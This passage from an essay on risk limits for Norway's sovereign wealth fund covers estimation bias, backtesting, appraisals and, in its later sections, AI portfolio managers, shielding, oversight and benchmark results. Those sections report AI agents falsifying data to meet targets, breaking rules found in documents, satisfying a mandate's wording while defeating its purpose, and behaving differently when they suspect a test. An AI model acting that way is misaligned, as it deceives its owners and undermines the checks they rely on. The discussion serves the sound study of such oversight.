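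The formula assumes that returns are normally distributed and independent from week to week, that the true Σ doesn't change, that n and T are both fairly large, and that the manager can choose weights almost freely. Caps on single positions should reduce the bias, because they limit how far the optimiser can follow chance patterns. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) proves that risk is underestimated even more when large movements are more common than under a normal distribution. By an approximation of Shepard's, raising the kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) from the normal 3 to 5 halves the effective number of observations. The manager with 50 securities would then have a true volatility of about 3.5, not 1.84.

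Pafka and Kondor also tested the formula on real daily returns from 400 large American stocks between 1991 and 1996. They made four groups of 100, optimised each group's portfolio on 600 days and measured its risk over the next 600. The realised risk was 1.36 times the forecast, compared with 1.20 under the formula. When they optimised on every other day and tested on the days in between, the ratio fell to 1.22. The formula therefore accounted for nearly all of the error from optimising, and changes in the market between the two periods probably caused the rest of the error in the first test.

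Most professionals use a factor model rather than estimating a separate covariance for every pair of stocks. The model explains each stock's return by its exposure to a smaller number of common influences, such as its country and industry, plus a part specific to that stock. Such a model would not forecast zero risk for the portfolio of four stocks, because each stock-specific part always adds some risk. In the formula for the bias, the number of factors replaces the number of securities.

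That is a great improvement, but global models have many factors. Shepard tested a model with 98 factors, using 156 equally weighted weekly returns, the same window as Norway's. For 500 optimised portfolios over about a decade, the forecasts were only about half of the true risk. For 500 random portfolios built from the same factors, they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

A factor model can also miss some risks. In Shepard's example, the model identifies cheap shares by comparing price with book value, while the manager using it compares price with earnings. The two methods produce similar but not identical lists. The optimiser hedges the risk that the model includes, which leaves the portfolio with a large bet on the difference between the lists. The model assigns almost no risk to that bet.

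The oil fund's present figure may still be accurate. Pafka and Kondor found almost no bias in the estimated risk of portfolios whose weights did not depend on the estimated Σ, even with 100 stocks and 100 observations. In a 2025 letter to the Ministry, Norges Bank reported that expected relative volatility had averaged 0.43 percentage points over the past five years and that this corresponded well with the fund's actual returns. If the bank had been optimising hard against its own risk model, actual returns should have varied more than the model forecast. The temptation to look for portfolios with low measured risk would grow if the limit began to bind, as would the temptation to understate risk in reports.

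### Later data and different data

If the Ministry hired a firm to recalculate the figure by the published rule, the firm would replay the same 156 weeks and get the same answer. For the portfolio of four stocks at the end of week 2, it would also report a risk of zero. A second calculation exposes a wrong holding or an altered program, but here the holdings and the program are correct.

Resampling the old returns doesn't solve the problem either. Statisticians often estimate the error in a figure with the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data. El Karoui shows that standard versions of the bootstrap generally estimate this bias incorrectly.

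Data that the manager did not use can reveal the hidden risk. New returns are the obvious source, and those from week 3 immediately exposed the four-stock portfolio. An owner who doesn't want to wait can use a longer history. Suppose a portfolio would have had no relative return in any of the past 156 weeks, and the measurer uses five years of data instead of three. The extra 104 weeks would show the portfolio's normal fluctuations, so the five-year figure would be √(104/260), or 63 percent, of the true volatility.

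Daily prices from the same three years would give a more accurate figure. The manager has made the relative returns cancel by the end of each week, but not every day. If daily returns are normal and independent, four fifths of the variance remains visible, so the daily figure would be 89 percent of the true volatility. Different closing hours make daily comparisons between countries less accurate, but this is a much smaller problem than a forecast of zero.

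The measurer could also multiply the published figure by 1/(1 − n/T). In Shepard's tests, the corrected forecasts for optimised portfolios were about as accurate as the ordinary forecasts for random ones. But the measurer would have to know n, the number of securities or factors the manager had optimised over. If the manager had not optimised at all, the correction for 50 securities would raise an accurate figure of 0.40 to 0.59.

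### Public rules and hidden tests

These remedies work less well if the manager knows about them. A manager who expects a five-year test can optimise over five years, and one who expects both weekly and daily tests can look for a portfolio that passes both. Each added test makes the search harder and the bias smaller, but some bias would still be possible with 7,000 companies to choose from.

The owner could keep its second model secret, but that would be uncomfortable for a public fund. A manager ought to know what it must do to comply, and citizens ought to be able to check whether it did. A secret model would also let the owner accuse a manager it wanted to get rid of.

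It is reasonable to let the published figure decide whether the manager is in breach, and to use the hidden one only to start an inquiry. If the published figure is 1.2 and the hidden one is 1.9, someone should ask why before concluding that anybody did anything wrong. The owner could publish a cryptographic commitment to the hidden model in advance and reveal the model a year later, so that everyone could confirm that nobody had adjusted it to catch or spare the manager. The measurer should not give the manager weekly pass-or-fail results, since with enough of them the manager can work out roughly what the hidden model contains.

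The owner can publish today the exact rule it will use to compare next year's returns with this year's forecast. The manager cannot optimise against this test, even knowing the rule, because future prices are not yet known. However, the owner has to wait for those returns before running the test.

### When markets turn

Models that give similar risk figures in calm markets can give different ones when the owner most needs a risk figure, even for a portfolio that nobody has optimised. A common alternative to weighting all weeks equally is to give recent weeks more weight. With a half-life of eight weeks, for instance, the latest eight weeks count for half of the estimate.

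Suppose a fund's true relative volatility is 0.60, triples to 1.80 for eight weeks during a crisis and then returns to 0.60. If each week's returns are typical of the volatility at the time, the two methods give these results:

| | Before the crisis | After eight weeks of crisis | One year after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| True volatility | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, 156 weeks | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
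| Half-life of eight weeks | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.61 |

At the height of the crisis, the fund is well within a limit of 1.25 by one accepted method and over it by another, and both figures are too low. A year later, the equal-weight figure is too high. It stays at 0.71 until the crisis weeks leave the window, then falls back to 0.60 without any trades.

The Norwegian figure has behaved in this way. Expected relative volatility was 0.41 at the end of September 2025, 0.09 lower than at the 2021 review. Norges Bank attributes the fall mainly to the pandemic weeks dropping out of the calculation. For Shepard's random portfolios, equally weighted forecasts were too low when volatility was rising (before 2000 and from late 2007) and too high in the years between. The European comparison of identical portfolios showed that results from banks' models also vary more for stress.

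A faster method has a drawback, because it would have pushed the fund in the example over its limit in the middle of the crisis, when trading is most expensive. Norges Bank adds that expected returns tend to be highest when volatility is high, so a fund may have to cut risk just when it could expect to earn the most from taking it. The bank wants the limit to leave enough room in turbulent periods. It considers 1.25 sufficient today but thinks a higher limit might become appropriate.

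That argument has some merit, but it comes from the party the limit restrains, and a higher limit would also allow more risk in calm years. The owner could instead ask for both figures and use them for different purposes. For example, it could use the slow one to judge compliance and the fast one to decide whether the manager must explain its positions within a few days.

### How long a backtest takes

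NBIM's principles require it to backtest its risk forecasts, which means comparing them with the returns that followed. An owner who suspects that a figure is too low needs to know how many weeks of returns are needed to check this suspicion.

Suppose a manager reports an expected relative volatility of 1.25 while the true figure is 1.5. The owner calculates the realised volatility and raises an alarm if it is above a threshold that an honest manager at 1.25 would exceed only 5 percent of the time. If returns are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.65 after 13 weeks, 1.45 after 52 weeks and 1.37 after 156 weeks. It is higher for shorter periods because volatility measured over a few weeks can vary a lot by chance. The next table gives the probability of an alarm.

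| True volatility | After 13 weeks | After 52 weeks | After 156 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (honest forecast) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.50 | 26% | 61% | 94% |
| 1.84 | 64% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2.50 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A manager who exceeds the limit by a fifth therefore has about a 39 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. Backtesting finds larger errors faster. The manager who optimised over 50 securities, with a true volatility of 1.84, will probably trigger the alarm within a quarter and almost certainly within a year.

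Testing every quarter instead of once a year finds more of them but also raises more false alarms. Over four separate quarters, the chance of at least one alarm is about 71 percent for the manager at 1.5 and 19 percent for the honest manager at the limit. An owner who treats every alarm as proof of misconduct would accuse the honest manager about once in five years.

The test is weaker on real returns than the table suggests. If extreme weeks are common, realised volatility varies more by chance, and an owner who sets the threshold as if returns were normal will get more false alarms. By Shepard's approximation, a year of returns with a kurtosis of 5 is about as informative as half a year of normal returns. Expected shortfall is even harder to test because it concerns rare events. Only 1.3 weeks a year should fall in the worst 2.5 percent. If such weeks were happening twice as often as forecast,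 an owner who raises an alarm at four or more in a year would notice about a quarter of the time.

A measurer with the full list of holdings can detect understated risk sooner by testing parts of the fund separately. If the fund consists of ten strategies whose relative returns are unrelated, and the model understates the risk of each in the same proportion, thirteen weeks provide ten sets of returns instead of one. The chance of detecting a true volatility of 1.5 then rises from 26 to 88 percent. Real strategies are seldom unrelated, so the gain would be smaller, but the owner can get it without waiting for more weeks of returns.

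The measurer can also test the forecast by taking the holdings on one day and calculating what they would have earned over the next 13 weeks if nobody had traded. The fund's actual returns reflect later trades as well as the original holdings, so a manager who lowers risk after the measurement date will have steady returns even if the forecast on that date was too low.

Norges Bank reports a comparison over five years, or about 260 weeks. If returns are normally distributed, realised volatility over that period should be within 9 percent of the true average 19 times out of 20, so a close match between forecast and realised volatility is fairly strong evidence that the forecasts were right on average. It is weaker evidence about any particular month, because forecasts that are too low in a crisis and too high for the next three years can still match the average well.

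### Assets without a market price

All these tests need prices, and the fund's unlisted property and renewable energy projects have none between sales. Norges Bank must model their weekly returns to include them in expected relative volatility. The bank told the Ministry that the modelling assumptions can at times materially affect the measured risk, and that short-term swings in listed markets have abruptly changed it. Because the bank can't sell an office block within days to reduce the measured risk, it considers the measure less useful for managing these assets than for managing shares.

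Appraisals also tend to follow the market with a delay, which makes property look less volatile than it is. Suppose a building's true value fluctuates by 5 percent a quarter, and each appraisal moves only halfway from the previous appraisal to the new value. The appraised value will fluctuate by 2.9 percent. An analyst who knows that appraisers move halfway can recover the 5 percent, but one who believes they move 70 percent of the way will get 3.7 percent, and the appraisals alone may not show which analyst is right. Norges Bank's forecast uses returns adjusted for this delay. The bank reports that adjusted and unadjusted returns give about the same realised relative volatility for the unlisted property, which suggests that the adjustment matters little to that figure at present.

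The level of the values is also uncertain. At the Ministry's suggestion, the Supervisory Council had the accounting and consulting firm BDO review how the bank values these assets. BDO's *Gjennomgang av verdivurdering og avkastningsmåling av unoterte investeringer* (2025) found the framework appropriate and the methods in line with best practice. Outside valuers appraise the properties every quarter, although the mandate requires only one appraisal a year. They must visit each building at least once a year, and the bank is supposed to replace them every five years. BDO examined more than 30 property valuations and found them consistent.

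One of BDO's examples, an anonymised and adjusted version of a real property, shows how much valuations can differ even when the method is sound. The valuer forecast the rent and costs for twelve years, assumed a sale in 2037 and discounted everything to today's value at 8.5 percent a year, which gave $351 million. A simpler method, which divides a normal year's net rent by the yield buyers currently demand and subtracts some costs, gave $337 million.

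The assumed sale accounts for $194 million of the higher figure, which is more than half. The valuer expected a buyer in 2037 to accept a yield of 7 percent. At 7.5 percent, the building would be worth about $338 million today. Nobody can know the yield in 2037, and an independent valuer can only make a more disinterested guess.

NBIM may override a valuer's assumptions if the disagreement could change the value by more than 5 percent in either direction. It must present such cases to its management and disclose them in the notes to its reports. BDO considered the threshold reasonable because valuers often work with an uncertainty of plus or minus 5 percent. But the rule lets the manager decide the largest disagreements. An owner could ask how often NBIM has raised a value and how often it has lowered one, since honest corrections should include both increases and decreases over time.

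The arrangement for renewable energy is less independent. NBIM maintains the valuation models. At the time of the review, a single outside firm, PwC, estimated the return investors would require and confirmed or changed the resulting value. BDO found this normal in a young market with few sales to compare. NBIM planned to add more valuers. Where the fund invests through another company's infrastructure fund, it generally accepts that company's valuation.

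BDO assessed procedures and methods but did not examine how the managers are paid, which could give them a reason to prefer high values. When Norges Bank's Supervisory Council discussed the Board's response in June 2025, it asked about the outside valuers and how the bank follows up on their methods and conclusions, and took note of the answers.

An error of 5 percent in every property appraisal would come to about NOK 19 billion, or less than a tenth of a percent of the fund. The same error would matter more to an owner with a fifth of its money in such assets. The best check for either owner is to compare each sale price with the last appraisal before the sale. Like a backtest, this comparison uses later data, but a fund that keeps its buildings for decades will have few sales to compare.

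### Prices that the fund moves itself

A very large fund helps to set the stock exchange prices at which others value its holdings, so even these prices are not fully independent of the fund.

Suppose the fund owns 9 million of a company's 100 million shares and the price is 100 kroner. It buys another 500,000, which pushes the price up by 2 percent. If it pays 101 kroner on average, the new shares cost 50.5 million kroner. The whole stake is now worth 969 million at the market price, which is 18.5 million more than the old stake's value before the purchase plus the cost of the new shares. The company has not changed, and the fund would lose the gain if it tried to sell. A custodian, an auditor and an outside risk firm would all record 969 million because they would use the same public price.

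Comparing the fund's return with the benchmark's removes some of this effect. If the fund buys every company in the index in proportion, the index rises too, and the relative return hardly changes. The distortion remains where the fund has a large active weight in a company whose shares trade little.

A fund's trading can also affect the price history behind the forecast. If news alone would move a share by 4 percent up or down each week, and the fund removes a quarter of each movement by buying after bad news and selling after good news, the recorded weekly volatility is 3 percent. A forecast based on that figure is accurate while the fund keeps trading this way. If the fund has to stop, perhaps because the government needs the money, volatility returns to 4 percent and the forecast is a quarter too low. The oil fund does something similar when it buys shares after a market fall to restore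 the index's 70 percent equity weight, though its purchases are probably small compared with all the trading in the market.

An independent measurer would need the fund's trading records, as well as its holdings, to look for these effects. It could then leave out the weeks in which the fund accounted for much of the trading in a share, and see whether the estimated risk changed. It could also report how long the largest stakes would take to sell. If 0.2 percent of a company's shares change hands each day and the fund limits itself to a tenth of that trading, selling a stake of 9.7 percent takes 485 trading days, or nearly two years. The weekly returns in the formula are a poor guide to the price the owner would get by the end of that sale.

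## What changes when the manager is an AI

The proposal's sixth premise is that exact limits and independent measurement still work when the manager is an AI. An AI manager is easier to watch than a person in several ways, but it may be better at finding portfolios that satisfy the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose.

### What becomes easier

A human trader can get around the compliance engine by phoning a broker, but an AI agent needs a connection to the broker to place an order. If only the engine holds the passwords to the fund's brokers, all the agent's orders have to pass through it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes the main engineering challenge as building fixed checks that an agent can't bypass and that don't delay its orders too much.

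The engine can also keep a fuller log for an AI manager than for a person, including the data the agent received, the model version, the text the agent wrote while deciding, and the order. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing AI portfolio managers, saves a record at each of the eight stages between the mandate and the finished portfolio. All but two of the stages run on ordinary code rather than a language model, so an auditor can repeat most of the steps and expect the same result.

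The biggest gain is that the owner can rerun the manager's decisions with different inputs, which is impossible with a person. An owner who has kept the model and its inputs can change the fund's expected relative volatility from 0.4 to 1.24 and see whether the agent still tries to add risk, then repeat the test with thousands of invented portfolios close to the limits. If the agent attempted no forbidden order in 3,000 independent tests, the owner could be 95 percent confident that it would attempt one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. That holds only if the agent behaves in tests as it does with real money.

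### What becomes harder

A program that searches for the best portfolio under a set of rules will also find gaps in those rules. Suppose one candidate portfolio in 10,000 passes every check but carries a risk the owner would reject. A person who considers 50 candidates has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. A program that tries a million will find about 100, and if they have higher expected returns than the others, it will choose one of them. It might buy the 95 shares that carry half of a company's votes, or a combination of stocks that showed no measured risk in the past three years.

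Speed is a problem too. The Citigroup trader took about 14 minutes to notice the mistaken basket, and an agent can place thousands of orders in that time. The owner can limit how fast the fund's risk can rise. If its expected relative volatility may rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, going from 0.3 to 1.25 takes at least ten days, which gives people time to ask questions.

Soft blocks also lose most of their value when the manager is an AI. They work because a warning makes a person stop and think, but an agent can immediately give a plausible reason for overriding it. A person should therefore decide whether to override a soft block.

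### Shielding

Computer scientists can restrict a learning program without having to understand it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a second program, the shield, between the environment and an agent that learns by trial and error. In one example, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to use as little energy as possible.

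1. The engineers write a safety condition. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds.

2. They model the environment. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The model needs only these ranges. It contains nothing about energy use, which is the part the agent has to learn.

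3. A program works out the states from which the agent can always keep the condition, whatever the water does within those ranges. This set is called the winning region, because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. A tank at 95 litres has not overflowed, but opening the valve would commit the agent to three seconds of inflow, or as much as 6 litres.

4. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the winning region. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and forces it open when the level gets too low.

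The shield takes future water levels into account, unlike a check of the present level. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it also restricts the agent as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment could otherwise force a violation. The proof holds for any agent, however complicated, but only in an environment that fits the model. If a fault let in 5 litres a second, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof.

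A shield can replace a forbidden action with a safe one of its own, which for a fund could mean buying shares nobody had chosen. It seems better to use another existing design, in which the agent ranks its preferred actions, ending with "do nothing", and the shield allows the first safe one. The shield also has to stay on after training, because punishing an agent for blocked actions doesn't guarantee that it will stop choosing them.

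### Position limits and risk limits

The pre-trade check on voting shares is already a simple shield, with the safety condition n / N ≤ 0.10. If the owner only wants to stop the manager from exceeding 10 percent by buying shares, the engine needs the fund's holdings, its open orders, the new order and the company's share count, but no predictions. As long as those records are right, the guarantee is exact and doesn't depend on how careful or skilled the manager is.

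To keep the fund below 10 percent at all times, the shield also has to allow for a company cancelling some of its own shares, which raises the fund's percentage holding. Suppose the model assumes that no company will cancel more than 2 percent of its shares before the fund can sell. The shield then has to stop purchases at 9.8 percent, for the same reason that the valve has to stay shut above 93 litres. This assumption could be wrong, but it concerns one simple event that companies normally announce beforehand.

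A shield for expected relative volatility depends much more on its model. The engine can calculate exactly whether an order would take today's forecast above 1.25. But tomorrow's prices will change the covariance matrix, so the shield needs an assumption about how far the forecast can rise before the fund can reduce its positions.

| Largest rise the model allows | Where the shield stops the manager |
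|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| By half | 0.83 |
| To double | 0.63 |
| To triple | 0.42 |

The Norwegian fund's figure rose by about half between the start of 2020 and 19 March that year. No proof can establish which row the owner should choose. Planning for a tripling means giving up two thirds of the room the Ministry allows, but if the owner plans for a rise of half, the fund may pass 1.25 in the next crisis even though the shield works as designed. In either case, the shield limits a forecast, which an optimising manager can make too low.

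Newer shields can work with probabilities. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user choose a risk threshold and can account for an opponent's worst-case behavior. It generates its model automatically from small computer games in which an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. This works because the game's code contains all of its rules, but nobody has equivalent code for the stock market.

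### The debate on provable guarantees

Shielding is a small example of a more ambitious idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a mathematical guarantee, which would have three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The Lean-Agent proposal for trading has a specification and a verifier but hardly any world model.

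Their main argument is that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software. Dickson adds that the most serious AI risks involve people and other living things, which nobody can model precisely or measure completely.

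*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's authors, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, provided that its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can then compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler, more cautious system if they diverge. For a fund, the obvious fallback is to stop taking new positions away from the index.

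A fund's holdings, orders and limits are already database entries, and owning a share is largely a matter of being listed in the right record. Dickson's objection therefore has little force against a proof about the cap on votes. It has more force against a proof about the fund's returns, which depend on what millions of people decide to buy and sell, and some of those people react to the fund. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of the world economy by hand, and hope that AI can help to build one. A model can also be too cautious, because one that allows for every conceivable crash would forbid almost every position.

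Guarantees are easier to give for short periods. If the model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong each day, a guarantee for a five-day week holds with at least 99.5 percent probability. For a year of 250 trading days, the minimum is only 78 percent. An owner who wanted such guarantees would have to renew them often.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model and a verifier hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches the world. This is still worthwhile for the cap on votes, since an auditor can check the model in an afternoon. For a volatility limit, the objection seems to me only partly right, because an explicit assumption that volatility will at most double is still easier to criticise than one hidden in a manager's program.

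ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple works, has moved towards problems better suited to proofs. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled one part of its programme on this approach and widened another from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including the verification of software and hardware.

### AI agents with a target to meet

A gate matters more if the agent it constrains is likely to try to get past it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 invented jobs, each with rules to follow and a performance target that conflicted with them. Each job had one version that demanded the result and another that only described a good result.

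In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients had a laboratory value of 10.0 or less, and the other 25 had 10.5. One model treated the higher values as possible typing errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25. Four AI judges scored the runs for severity, and the researchers counted a run as a violation when the median score indicated an intentional one.

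| Model | Target described | Result demanded | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
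| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Violation rates vary widely between models, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Even for the best result, no violations in 40 scenarios, the true rate for similar jobs could still be almost 9 percent. Only four of the jobs were in finance, and several of these models already have successors.

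A new version of a model is not necessarily safer. Across nine product families, the violation rate rose in four and fell in five. It rose from 6 percent with GPT-5.1 to 21 percent with GPT-5.5, but fell from 56 to 44 percent between two versions of Gemini. An owner would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the manager changed models. The tests would also have to resemble the real job. In two scenarios with nearly the same tools and data, the models cheated in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant application.

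The agent in the clinical trial left the eligibility rule alone and changed the data. An AI manager with write access to appraisals or company classifications could do the same, and the compliance engine would then correctly apply the mandate's rules to false inputs.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where an agent finds a rule. It gave 12 open models 97 office tasks, including payments that lacked an approval. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so the agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another it was in an internal document that the task referred to.

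| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Agent told to keep going until the task is done | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When the rule was in a document and the agent was told to keep going, violation rates ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The agents had rarely missed the rule. In 98 percent of these violations, a tool had displayed the rule before the agent began using the work tools, and in 89 percent of a smaller sample, the agent had written it down first.

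Giving an AI manager the mandate as a document to read would therefore be a weak safeguard. Agents most often broke a rule by using an emergency option meant for other situations after the normal route had failed. A soft block that the agent can override is this kind of option.

Good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence than it used to be, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system could detect a test and behave differently during it. More capable models may also become better at evading oversight, and *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how well current methods would continue to work. The owner can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real trading days, but a limit in the order gate works whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

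### AI agents with a portfolio

Two experiments in 2026 come closer to fund management. In one, *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five language models traded 17 American shares and six cryptocurrencies for 30 days at live prices with imaginary money. They made decisions every four hours under written rules, and a program checked each decision against the hard limits.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Return |
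|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 4.4% |

Many of the breaches were arithmetic mistakes. The agents accounted for the limit on holdings of a single asset but incorrectly added up their existing position, the new order and the price change. An ordinary pre-trade check would have stopped these orders. An owner who looked only at returns would have learned little about compliance, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same but differed by 20 percentage points in compliance. The agents' explanations were also a poor guide to compliance. DeepSeek-V3.2 often complied while giving little sign that it had checked the rules, and it sometimes relied on incorrect information about its own portfolio.

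Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, tested whether an AI manager can internalize its mandate through training. Their programs divided money among ten exchange-traded funds holding shares, bonds or commodities. The mandate's six rules had different thresholds for rising markets, falling markets and crises. For example, shares had to make up 40 to 80 percent of the portfolio in a rising market but at most 30 percent in a crisis. The researchers trained the programs on prices up to 2020 and tested them on January 2021 to May 2026.

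| Manager | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for return only (two versions) | 96–98% | 98–100% | 92–116% |
| Trained with a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% |
| Trained with the rules built in | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% |
| Simple formula, rules applied to every portfolio | 0% | 0% | 58% |

Building the rules into the AI manager's training helped a lot, but the manager was still in breach on a quarter of crisis days, when the owner needs the limits most. A simple formula that started from equal weights and moved to a permitted portfolio never broke a rule, and it earned more than the manager trained with the rules. The test covered only 97 crisis days and left out trading costs. Yıldız and colleagues still consider a check on live orders essential, and see training as a way to reduce how often that check intervenes.

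The most worrying result involved a manager that had no breaches on any test day. The permitted ranges for different markets had been set to overlap widely, and the trained manager found a portfolio that was allowed in all of them and kept to it. The difference in its share of equities between good and bad markets shrank from 26 percentage points to 1. The mandate was meant to make the manager reduce risk in a crisis, and no compliance report would have shown that it had stopped doing so. An owner can check for this problem before hiring any manager by testing whether one portfolio satisfies every version of the rules.

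### One kind of AI in several roles

A fund could end up using the same model to write the rules in code, check the orders and manage the money. A second check can catch what the first one missed. If two checks each miss 1 percent of bad orders and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 bad orders. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation and stress that it requires independent failures. If a tenth of each check's errors come from a weakness that both share, both will miss about 11 in 10,000, and if all of the errors come from that weakness, the second check adds nothing.

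Copies of one model are a poor choice for encoding the mandate twice, and they share other weaknesses too. If the manager and the checker are copies of the same model, a misleading news article that leads the manager to buy a share could also mislead a checker that reads it.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a copy of the manager might be a better checker than one would expect. When they later asked the models to judge their own runs, the models labelled between 61 and 96 percent of their violations as unethical. At those rates, a copy would still miss up to 39 percent of violations, and the judging model in the experiment had no target of its own to meet.

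It is safest to leave the checking to fixed code. *FinSkillBench* (2026) includes 40 tasks in which an AI agent has to test a portfolio against four to six limits, such as caps on the largest position or on the share held in one industry. Once someone has settled the definitions, a short program can do these calculations reliably, and the text of a news article cannot affect how it compares a number with a limit.

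AI is more useful for drafting the rules and inventing test cases, preferably using models from a different developer than the manager's. People should still approve the result. In *OpenPM*, a language model turns a description such as "a cautious retiree" into numerical limits, which the program then enforces. If the model's confidence in its interpretation is low, the program flags the mandate and uses a "balanced" preset. This preset allows up to 10 percent in one company, compared with 5 percent under the "conservative" preset. If a cautious client's description is unclear, the program could therefore correctly enforce a limit twice as high as the client wanted.

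### Whether limits replace trust

Where a gate can check a limit from reliable records, the owner has much less need to trust the AI's motives. A gate that enforces a 10 percent limit on holdings of a company's voting shares will stop an agent from buying more, whether the agent wants control of the company or has miscounted. The owner must instead trust the people who run the gate, supply the share counts and keep the passwords. That is still an improvement, because their work is simpler than the manager's and outsiders can inspect it.

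A risk limit shifts more of the owner's trust to the market model, and inspecting the model can't show that the next crisis will resemble it. The owner can depend less on the model by adding limits that need no forecast, such as a minimum overlap with the index. These limits also restrict how far a manager that has bad intentions or misunderstands its task could move the fund from the portfolio the owner chose.

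Inside the limits, the manager's motives matter as much as before. Suppose an AI manager keeps using a broker that charges too much, and this costs the fund 0.1 percent of its value a year, spread evenly over the weeks. For the Norwegian fund, that would be about NOK 21 billion a year. Expected relative volatility would not change, because the loss would be the same each week. The holdings would not change either, so the fund would still meet every position limit. Somebody would have to compare the prices the fund paid with those available elsewhere to find the loss.

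## What follows a breach, and who may change the rules

A fund can breach a limit without its manager making a trade. Suppose a fund with a 10 percent limit holds 9.7 percent of a company's voting shares, and the company cancels 4 percent of all its voting shares, none of them the fund's. The fund now holds 9.7 of every 96 shares, or 10.1 percent. This is a passive breach, which is one caused by market moves, company actions or other outside events. An active breach is caused by the manager's own trade. Pre-trade checks can't prevent a passive breach because there is no order to check. A safety margin would have prevented this breach only if the fund had stopped buying at 9.6 percent.

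The mandate therefore needs a rule for what happens after a breach. The proposal's seventh premise is that the owner controls this rule, and that nobody else can quietly change the limits, the model or the code.

### Sell, set a deadline or use judgement

To get back to 10 percent, the fund has to sell slightly more than 0.1 percent of the company. An automatic rule would trigger the sale at once. If 0.2 percent of the company's shares change hands on a normal day, that sale equals half a day's trading and would probably push the price down. The sale may also be unnecessary. If the company increases its share count by 2 percent a month later by issuing shares to its employees, the fund's stake falls to 9.9 percent without a sale.

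A deadline gives the manager time and is still easy to check, but a single deadline can't suit every breach. A fund that limits itself to a tenth of daily trading can sell 0.02 percent of this company a day, so it needs six days. If the listed company in which the oil fund holds 25.2 percent lost its real estate exemption, the fund would have to sell 15.2 percent of it, which takes 760 trading days at the same pace. A deadline of 30 days would be generous in one case and very expensive in the other. The owner could use a formula instead:

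trading days allowed = e / (0.1 × v)

Here e is the excess, as a percentage of the company's shares, and v is the percentage traded on a normal day. A program can calculate both from public data. The formula doesn't work for office blocks, which don't trade daily.

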